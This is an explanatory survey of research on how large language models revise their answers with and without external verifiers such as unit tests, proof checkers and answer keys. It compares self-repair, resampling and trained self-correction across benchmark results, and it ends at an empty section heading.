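# Large language models' reliance on feedback from external verifiers, compared with reasoning without tests

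## What an external verifier does, and how its effect is measured

Large language models often get a question wrong on the first try and right on a later one, so people who build on them have them revise their answers. In the simplest version, the prompt contains the question, the model's earlier answer and a request to review it. In another version, something outside the model, called an *external verifier*, judges the answer first, and that judgement goes into the prompt or determines whether the model revises at all. The verifier can be a unit test that runs a program, a proof checker that checks a formal proof, an answer key, or a separate grader, human or machine, that reads an essay.

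Coding agents depend on a loop of writing a program, running the tests, reading the error and editing. It is hard to establish how much the verifier's judgement contributes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model revises its own answer with no outside information about whether it is right. They found that this tended to lower accuracy on reasoning problems. They traced the gains reported in earlier studies to *oracle labels*, meaning that the experimenters had used the answer key to check each answer and had stopped revising once it was right. Whether such a gain can be attributed to the model's reasoning, the answer key or a second try depends on which conditions the experiment compared, and the same problem arises with programs, proofs and essays.

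### What a verifier can and cannot certify

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A pass shows only that the program gives the expected output on that input, and test suites often cover few inputs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) used 80 times as many tests for the same problems, and the measured success rate at the first attempt fell by up to 23%.

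A failed test isn't conclusive either. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, in which a test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording. The bug report never mentions the warning and the agent cannot see the test, so a correct fix can fail. Removing such tasks proved difficult. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks in the cleaned-up benchmark that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct work. Another OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. Some of its tests require implementation details that the prompt left out, and others check so little that an incomplete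 fix passes.

Proof checkers give a much stronger guarantee. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, accepts a proof only if the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in force. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, even after the strictest available check, a user still has to trust, among other things, that Lean's logic is sound, that the small program implementing it is correct, and that the theorem statement contains no human error. The last of these matters most in practice. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives the example of someone who defines a complicated-looking statement, names it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and proves it. The statement may have no bearing on the real Riemann hypothesis, even if the proof is flawless.

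A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer. Lean is very nearly sound relative to the formal statement, unlike a finite set of unit tests. But a sound verifier may still reject right answers, or even reject everything. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026), 30 problems used a notation for sums that the study's version of Lean's library no longer parses, so every attempt at those problems failed regardless of its quality.

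Checking against an answer key shows only whether the final answer matches the stored one, so a correct number reached through faulty reasoning passes. A program usually has to extract the answer from the model's text first, which adds errors. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted an answer as wrong if the program could extract nothing usable from it, which happened with 18 of one model's 1,319 first answers. Answer keys can also contain mistakes, as some of HumanEval's reference solutions did until *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* fixed them.

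An essay usually has nothing to execute, and its grader may be another language model with a list of criteria. Such a grader can assess qualities that no test captures, but its verdict is not a guarantee. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, point out that a model's verdict can share the blind spots of the answer it evaluates. They also note that even with a good verifier, a failed check shows that something is wrong but not which part caused the failure or how much of the work to discard.

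A program can pass its checks and still be wrong, so careful experimenters avoid scoring a model only on the checks it worked from. *Visible tests* are tests the model can see or run while working, and *hidden tests* are those the experimenters keep back to score the final result. SWE-bench keeps back two sets. Tests in the first set fail before the official fix and pass after it, so they show whether the bug is gone. Tests in the second pass both before and after, so they show whether the patch broke something else. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, counted a program as a success only if it passed both visible and hidden tests. Experimenters can also use hidden tests to distinguish a *genuine correction*, which removes the fault and gives correct behaviour on cases the model never received, from a *superficial edit*, which changes the text or satisfies the visible check but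 leaves the fault in place.

### Four things a feedback loop supplies

In *self-repair*, a model receives a program that failed a test, along with *execution feedback* (whatever running the program returned, such as pass or fail, error messages, or expected against actual output), and writes a new program. If the new program passes, the error message may not be the only reason, because the repair loop also supplied three other things.

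Part of the benefit of verifier feedback can come from the extra attempt it gives the model. Models usually sample their output with some randomness, so asking again can produce a different program, which may be right. *Resampling* means asking the original question again without showing the earlier attempt, and it more or less isolates the value of the extra attempt.

The prompt also contained the earlier attempt. This saves work if the program was nearly right, but it may also lead the model to repeat the same mistake. *Anchoring* is a model's tendency to write something close to its earlier attempt when that attempt is in the prompt.

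By "feedback", people usually mean the error message itself. To isolate its effect, an experimenter can replace the real message with *placebo feedback*, which has the form of feedback but contains no information about the specific error.

The verifier also supplied a rule for when to stop. The loop revised this program because it failed, and did not change the programs that passed. Such a rule can help even if the model receives no part of the verdict.

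| Procedure | Another attempt | Earlier attempt in prompt | Information about the error | Verifier decides what to redo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic self-correction | yes | yes | no | no |
| Resampling until a check passes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Retry with failed attempt and placebo | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Retry with error message alone | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Self-repair | yes | yes | yes | yes |

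Comparing two rows of the table that differ in only one column roughly isolates the effect of one ingredient. Li and Li also separated two parts of the prompt, varying the instruction to produce a correct proof independently of the notice of an earlier failure, because either could change the result. Resampling often serves as the "no feedback" condition in these experiments, but as the table shows, it usually still relies on a verifier to end the retries.

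### The value of leaving right answers alone

The stopping rule can matter a great deal, and a short calculation shows why. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first. Revision spoils a share $h$ of the right answers and mends a share $c$ of the wrong ones. If the model revises everything, its accuracy afterwards is

$$a(1-h) + (1-a)c$$

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly at first ($a = 0.8$), then changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones ($h = 0.1$) and corrects 30% of its wrong answers ($c = 0.3$). The right answers it keeps contribute 0.72 to its final accuracy, and the corrected answers contribute 0.06. Its accuracy therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.78, even though it corrected almost a third of its mistakes.

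Now let a verifier return only the wrong answers for revision. The original 0.80 stays untouched, the same 0.06 comes on top, and accuracy reaches 0.86. The model's skill at revising is identical in the two cases. All eight points of difference come from the right answers that nobody asked it to reconsider. (This assumes that the model mends the same share of wrong answers whether or not the prompt announces that they are wrong. If the announcement helps, the loop would land above 0.86, and the excess would be an effect of information.)

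Revising everything pays only if it mends more than it spoils:

$$c(1-a) > ha$$

Equivalently, the starting accuracy has to be below $c/(c+h)$, which is 0.75 in the example. An accurate model is hard to improve this way because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right answers that revision could make wrong.

Zhang arrived at the same identity and measured its terms for 29 models with openly available weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose by 25.5 points, because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. But about 89% of its first answers were right, so it corrected 122 answers and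 made 159 wrong, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. A perfect verifier would have protected those 159 answers, and accuracy would have risen by 3.7 points with no change to the revisions themselves.

Running more rounds doesn't fix the revise-everything policy. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if $h$ and $c$ stay fixed, accuracy moves towards $c/(c+h)$ wherever it started. In the example, it falls from 0.80 to 0.78, 0.768 and 0.761, eventually settling at 0.75. The damage rate can also be far higher than the example's 10%; it was close to 94% in some of the paper's own repair runs.

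Real verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers, which leaves the errors unrevised, and sometimes reject right answers, which may then be made wrong in revision. Wu and colleagues call these mistakes false acceptance and false rejection. With a false-acceptance rate of 20% and a false-rejection rate of 10%, the 0.86 above falls to 0.84, so a moderately unreliable verifier keeps most of the benefit in this example. A verifier's acceptance rate is a poor measure of progress because, if its error rates shift as the answers change, it can accept more answers while the true share of right answers falls.

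### The value of trying again

Researchers usually report success over several attempts as *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, averaged over tasks. *Pass@1* is the ordinary success rate of a single attempt. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues drew $n$ samples per task (200 in their case), counted the number $m$ that passed the tests, and computed

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

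The fraction is the probability that $k$ samples, picked at random from the $n$, include no correct one. The simpler formula $1-(1-m/n)^k$ is too low on average. With one correct sample among four and $k = 2$, it gives 0.44 instead of 0.5, the share of possible pairs that contain the correct sample.

A pass@k score is achievable in practice only if something can identify a correct attempt among the k samples. Codex-S, one of Chen and colleagues' models, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the unit tests selected the answer and 44.5% when the answer was the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability. Selecting with the tests therefore raised the score by 33 percentage points over selecting by probability, without the model receiving any feedback from the tests.

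Retries raise the score even without feedback, and an experiment on feedback has to subtract that gain. If a model solves half of a set of tasks with probability 0.6 per attempt and never solves the other half, one attempt scores $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$. Two blind attempts, made without feedback, score $0.5 \times (1 - 0.4^2) = 0.42$. A study that compared self-repair with a single attempt could easily attribute this 12-point gain to the error messages. The first attempt fails on 70% of tasks, and a blind second attempt solves 12 of those 70 points, or about 17% of the failures. Repair therefore has to fix more than about 17% of failures here before any improvement can be attributed to feedback.

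This bar depends on how difficulty varies across tasks, so it can't be calculated from the average score alone. If the model had a 30% chance of solving each task, a blind retry would fix 30% of failures. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that a 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is 0.36, but a blind retry would fix only about 12% of failures, because more than half of them come from the problem the model almost never solves.

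The experimenter therefore has to run the resampling condition and measure it. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, did this with small code models. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, feedback appeared to gain 12.2 points over a single attempt, and turned out to do worse than the same number of blind retries. The randomness in the sampling is essential here. With it switched off, Verma's model returned the same program byte for byte every time, which would have made resampling look worthless. (Verma's "pass@1 at k=8" means the share of tasks solved within eight retries, so it is nearer to what others call pass@k than to pass@1.)

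### Equal budgets and the same tasks

In a *matched-budget* comparison, every condition gets the same number of attempts or tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. The choice between attempts and tokens can greatly change the comparison. Li and Li ran repair for up to 64 attempts, with the earlier failed proofs and error messages in the prompt. On one of their models, a repair attempt averaged about 9,100 input tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. They therefore repeated the comparison with equal total tokens, and again with only generated tokens counted. Counting only generated tokens favours repair most, because it leaves out the long prompts.

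The conditions should also face the same tasks, because some tasks are harder for every condition. Researchers commonly compare the results with McNemar's test. They set aside the tasks that both conditions solved or both failed, count the tasks that only one solved, and calculate how often a fair coin would split those at least as unevenly. In one of İşcan's comparisons, over 290 pairings of a task with a model, one condition alone succeeded on 25 and the other alone on 7. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about twice in a thousand trials. Chandrahas (2026) notes in *evalci* that the paired test has more power to detect a real difference than a comparison of overall percentages when tasks that are hard for one condition tend to be hard for the other. Finding no significant difference on McNemar's test doesn't establish that two conditions are equally good, particularly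 when only a few tasks separate them.

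## Reasoning problems revised with and without a checker

By 2023, several groups had reported that language models could improve their answers to reasoning questions by criticising them. Huang and colleagues repeated some of those experiments, first with the answer key used during revision and then without it. They used GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), and 100 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs more than one fact. The models had no documents to consult.

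Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in the prompt, for at most two rounds. In one condition, the loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model and task | First answer (%) | Answer key stops the loop (%) | Model decides alone, two rounds (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
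| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Accuracy rose in every row with the answer key and fell in every row without it. Some differences are tiny (one question, for GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA), but GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy without the key on both datasets they were tested on.

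Two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, owed their reported gains to this protection of right answers. On multiple-choice questions, the answer key also narrows the options, because the loop continues only when the model's last choice was wrong. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so after one wrong choice, two random guesses among the other four, without repeats, would correct half of a model's errors. GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its errors with the key, so most of its 14-point gain could have come from elimination.

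Without the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA halved after a single round of review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant and that a request to review makes the model more likely to choose one. The wording of the request also mattered a lot. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when asked to verify and explain its answer. None of the wordings they tried raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

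Huang and colleagues also found two ways to produce an apparent gain without an answer key. One is to describe the task better in the feedback prompt than in the first prompt. On a constrained writing task, self-correction in an earlier study had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. The other way is to compare a method that uses many responses with a single response. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds reached 83.0% on GSM8K, against 76.7% for a single answer, but a majority vote over nine independent responses, the same number the debate used, reached 88.2%.

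### A sound checker, with and without criticism

Nobody has an answer key for a question they actually need answered. For some problems, though, a program can check a proposed answer without knowing one in advance. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose problems of this kind and avoided multiple-choice questions, where criticism can work by elimination alone. They gave GPT-4 100 instances of each of four tasks:

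- Game of 24: combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a small network, with a fixed number of colours, so that no two connected points match.
- Blocksworld: plan a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld: the same planning problems with the names of the actions and conditions disguised.

In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a second call to GPT-4 accepted or criticised it. If the second call rejected the solution, the criticism and the full history of attempts went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In the sound-verifier conditions, a program judged the solutions instead. Its feedback was only that the answer was wrong, the first error it found, or every error. Finally, the researchers removed the feedback and the history, and gave GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly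 until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

| Condition (% solved) | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 judges itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Same prompt, up to 15 attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
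| Same prompt, up to 25 attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Majority vote over 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

GPT-4 does poorly as its own judge mostly because it rejects correct answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. After each such rejection, the loop continued to later attempts, which were usually worse. GPT-4's overall accuracy of 72% on the colourings is misleading, because most of them were wrong and it rejected nearly all of them. In Blocksworld, where it rejected only 15% of correct plans, judging its own plans improved its results.

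On three of the four tasks, repeating the same prompt kept most or all of the gain from the sound verifier, so the text of the criticism and the record of past failures contributed little there. Extra attempts alone weren't enough, since a majority vote over 15 answers barely changed the score. GPT-4 needed both many attempts and a program that could recognise a correct answer.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that feedback content matters much less than earlier work had claimed, but their Blocksworld result is an exception. The model solved 87% of problems when its first error was pointed out, compared with 68% when it was given the same number of fresh attempts and 60% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. With 100 problems, the 19-point gap between the first two results is hard to attribute to chance. The same feedback had no effect in Mystery Blocksworld, whose problems have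 the same structure. Perhaps a precise error report helps when the model can already handle the task well enough to use it.

### When a model can run the check itself

The models in these experiments are old, and later ones do better at some kinds of intrinsic self-correction. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on three types of task, giving them no outside feedback on whether to revise.

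The clearest gains came on SAT, a task with an explicit check. The model has to assign true or false to variables so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. All five models improved significantly after one revision. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Revision turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the problems.

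Gains were smaller and less consistent on reasoning-heavy questions. On the open-ended part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, all five models improved by 1.4 to 11.7 points. On the multiple-choice part, only two improved significantly, and two got slightly worse. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, two of the five models improved significantly.

The third type was word games, in which a model taking a second look can compare strategies even when there is no single correct move. Results were mixed. Two models improved significantly at Wordle, one at Hangman and two at Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at Codenames, where it replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns.

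Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easily a solver could check an answer to each BBEH sub-task. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain, where 1 is a perfect match. This supports their view that checkability matters, though graph colouring is just as easy to check and GPT-4 had failed at it. An easy check presumably helps only if the model can carry it out reliably.

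The study's baseline was a single first answer, so the revised answers used more computation. An extra sample alone can't explain the gains, because always replacing the first answer with a blind second one does no better on average. But a longer first attempt might have done as well, and the study didn't test this. It also didn't compare revision with a majority vote.

Revision can help on some questions and hurt on others, so the obvious remedy is to revise selectively. In Zhang's study of 82 combinations of model and task, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Zhang then trained classifiers, called gates, to decide whether to revise an answer based on information available after the first attempt, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer has the expected format.

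In some cases the gate worked very well. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised everything and 86.0% with the gate. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, however, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%. Even when the best of three policies (never revise, always revise, or use the gate) was chosen for each combination, accuracy ended up below that of the first answers in ten cases.

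Signals available before revision can sometimes show when to revise, but not reliably. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every gate was tested on data that wasn't used to develop it. The gates were also trained on labelled examples of helpful and harmful revisions, so they depended on an answer key during training, though not at run time.

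### The same error attributed to someone else

A model that leaves its mistake alone may be unable to see it, or may be able to see it and still not act. To separate these, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one condition it appeared in the model's own unfinished response, and in the other it appeared in the user's message. The errors ranged from an off-by-one answer to a trivial question up to faults in long mathematical solutions. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

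$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

where each $A$ is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. If a model recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message and 15% of the same errors in its own response, its blind spot is 75%.

The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this average by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. Most of Tsui's errors were planted, so the average doesn't show that models could fix two thirds of their own errors if someone else presented them. When errors the models had made themselves were presented as the user's, the models corrected them in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch.

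Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, varied the label more finely. They planted a false intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and kept only the tasks on which the model then failed to correct it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the comparison conditions, they first repeated the claim byte for byte as a user's message, as a calculator's output, or as an entry in a "memory" block supplied by the system. They measured whether the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

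Relabelling raised that rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in the 10 of 12 combinations of model and task where the effect was significant. Each combination had 30 tasks. On arithmetic, the memory label raised the rate from 0% to 86.7% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 16.7% to 70.0% for Qwen2.5-72B. Repeating the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning raised its rate by only 6.7 points, which could be chance, so the repetition itself explains little of the effect.

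Relabelling did not significantly change final accuracy in any of the comparisons. Without it, the two large models reached the right final answer in 70% to 77% of the arithmetic trials, usually by recalculating the value without mentioning the mistake. With the memory label, Llama flagged far more errors, but its final accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, a drop that could be due to chance at this sample size.

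The experiment is therefore good evidence about why models don't announce their errors, but weak evidence about how to get more right answers. Chen and colleagues argue that models can check such a claim but haven't learned to treat part of their own reasoning as something separate that they can reject. They attribute this to training that mostly rewards responding to outside messages. However, the meaning of the tag seems to matter as well as the role of the message. When they replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense tag in the same system message, Qwen's rate was 30%, no better than with plain brackets around the claim.

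Tsui also traces the effect to training. In four of the common instruction datasets he examined, the median example contains no correction markers such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 markers, respectively. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the datasets generated by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%.

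### Models as checkers of one another

If a model is a poor judge of text it treats as its own, a different model might judge that text better. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used 37 models as both solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems. They measured how accurate a solver would be if it kept producing new answers until a verifier accepted one. With enough attempts, final accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are right, so they define the verifier's gain as that share minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier.

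Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers. If the verifier also accepts 30% of wrong answers, about 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the solver alone. If it accepts 80% of wrong answers, the gain falls to about 3 points. A verifier that accepts nearly everything adds little here, even if it accepts every right answer.

Models gained least from verifying their own answers, somewhat more from verifying those of other models in the same family, and most from verifying those of models in other families. Stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. Across families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's text resembled what they would have written. These are correlations, but they fit the warning from Cai and colleagues about shared blind spots.

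Reasoning training widened the difference by making Qwen models better at judging other families and reducing their gain from judging themselves. Part of the reason may be that these models have already checked their own solutions. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. However, a model can write about checking its work without catching any errors.

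Verification helped more on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, Sudoku and school or competition mathematics than on factual recall questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing it. The verifier in these experiments only selected among newly generated answers, so the results don't show whether a second model's criticism would help the first one revise.

### Models trained to correct themselves

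The best case for intrinsic self-correction is a model trained specifically to do it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced one such training method, SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the model answers each problem twice, and a checker scores both answers. At test time it also answers twice, but it gets no verdict on the first answer and is told only that there might be an error.

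Simpler training had failed in two ways. Models that imitated successful corrections learned to fix the errors in the training set but did worse on the errors they now made themselves. Models rewarded for a right second answer learned to give the best first answer they could and then leave it alone. SCoRe begins with a stage that rewards the second answer while holding the first close to what the original model would have written. In the next stage it rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

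$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant, ideally above 1. A change from right to wrong receives a reward of $1 - \alpha$, which is negative if $\alpha$ exceeds 1. The full objective also penalises drifting too far from the original model.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on its first answers and 41.4% on its second. After SCoRe training, it scored 60.0% and then 64.4%. Revision had lowered the score by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Nearly all of this improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where this happened fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where revision corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, revision raised the score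 of a Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained with SCoRe from 52.4% to 64.6%, and most of its advantage over the original model came instead from fixing more programs.

However, the gap between a model's two answers isn't the fairest measure of success. Taken at face value, the reward formula gives $1 + \alpha$ for a wrong answer followed by a right one and only 2 for two right answers, so when $\alpha$ is above 1, a model gets a higher reward if its first answer is wrong. SCoRe's first answers show little sign of this, but a stricter test is to compare SCoRe with a model trained to answer once. Kumar and colleagues trained such a model, and its first answer scored 61.8% on MATH. SCoRe's second answer scored 2.6 percentage points higher, a difference of 13 of the 500 test problems, but required generating two answers.

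Kumar and colleagues also compared SCoRe's revisions with independent attempts, using the same number of responses for each. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. This is better evidence for intrinsic self-correction than any of the prompting results, because the revisions beat the same number of extra attempts without a verdict at test time. An external verifier was still essential, since the model had learned when to revise from the verifier's scores.

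Later methods still use reinforcement learning. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes two of them: S²R, which trains verification and correction as separate skills, and ReVISE, which trains a verifier inside the model. The paper credits reinforcement learning, rather than imitation of examples, with making self-correction usable. Tsui's 76% reduction came from imitation, but it may not contradict this account, because Tsui tested planted errors. Kumar and colleagues had found that imitation can teach a model to fix errors from a fixed set without helping it fix its own.

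Training of this kind can't supply facts that the model lacks at test time. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when an error comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, the model's own feedback cannot identify what is missing. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tried to remove that obstacle by showing models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their wrong answers together with the right ones. Each model wrote itself a hint that was not supposed to reveal the answer, then tried the question again with the hint.

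Average accuracy rose by only 4.4 points, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains. The models may have been bad at writing hints, which is a slightly different skill from finding errors. Even the 4.4 points may overstate the value of the hints, because the experiment didn't have the models retry the missed questions without hints for comparison.

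## Failed programs shown back to the model, compared with fresh attempts

Short programs suit this comparison because a test suite takes very little compute to run and gives the same result every time. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave an early report of large gains. In their method, Self-Debugging, a model writes a program, receives a message about it and rewrites it, for up to ten rounds. They varied the detail in the message on two tasks with unit tests. One was translating C++ functions into Python, with all ten tests in the prompt. The other was MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, one of which was in the prompt.

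| Model and task (% correct) | First program | Told only "wrong" | Test results | Test results and the model's explanation of its code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, translation | 80.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4, translation | 77.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 90.4 |
| Codex, MBPP | 61.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 |

In three of the four rows, the verdict alone produced about three quarters of the gain or more. In the fourth, GPT-4's translations, most of the gain came only when the message included the test results. Running the tests mattered even when the message left the results out. When no tests were run, the model had to judge its own program, and with the simplest message Codex's score on MBPP fell to 57.6%, although GPT-4's still rose to 76.0%.

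The baseline in the table is a single program, so the gains include any benefit from making more attempts. The researchers did compare debugging with drawing more samples on Spider, a set of questions answered with database queries. One debugged query was as accurate as a choice among 16 samples. But Spider has no unit tests, so they chose the sample with the most common result, which is a much weaker filter than a test suite.

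*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair loops with the same number of independent samples, checked against the same tests. The count for each loop included both first drafts and repairs. On APPS, a collection of problems that range from introductory exercises to programming competitions, GPT-4's pass rate with ten drafts and one repair of each was 1.05 times that of 20 independent samples. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, the ratio fell to 0.97.

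With the best settings, GPT-4 improved by up to 8% on APPS and Code Llama by up to 10% on HumanEval, both in relative terms. GPT-3.5 gained little on either benchmark. For every model, generating more drafts helped more than repairing the same draft more times on the same budget. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one close to a correct program.

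Their loop also had the model explain each failure before repairing it, and they suspected that the explanations were the weak point. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations for GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 did better at every budget than it did with its own explanations or with independent samples. They also had 16 people with programming experience comment on 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the human comments and 33.3% with its own explanations. On a quick reading, the researchers judged 32 of 80 explanations by GPT-4 inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 by people.

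Better feedback clearly led to better repairs here, but the test output was available in both conditions, so the difference measures what a good diagnosis adds to that output. A comment from a stronger programmer can also contain part of the solution.

### Four kinds of retry

Verma separated the effect of seeing the failed program from the effect of seeing the test output. The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 378 tasks of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model first wrote one program per task with randomness switched off. Tasks that failed then got up to eight retries, with the same sampling settings in every condition:

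- A fresh attempt used the original prompt with nothing added.
- The placebo condition added the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect.
- The feedback condition added the failed program and the test output, with the failing input and the expected and actual results.
- The reflection condition also asked the model to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

| Model (% of tasks solved) | First program | Fresh attempts | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
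| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

The two smaller models, 1.5B and 3B, scored 6 to 7 points lower when shown their failed programs than when they made fresh attempts, a statistically significant difference. The difference at 7B was not significant. Compared with the placebo, the test output added nothing at 1.5B, 2.6 points at 3B and 0.8 points at 7B, and none of these differences was significant.

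Fresh attempts also used the fewest tokens at every model size. The 1.5B model generated 63,000 tokens in total with fresh attempts, 129,000 with feedback and 345,000 with reflection. This was partly because fresh attempts succeeded sooner and so needed fewer retries. Across the conditions, about half of the total gain came within the first two retries.

### Anchoring on the failed program

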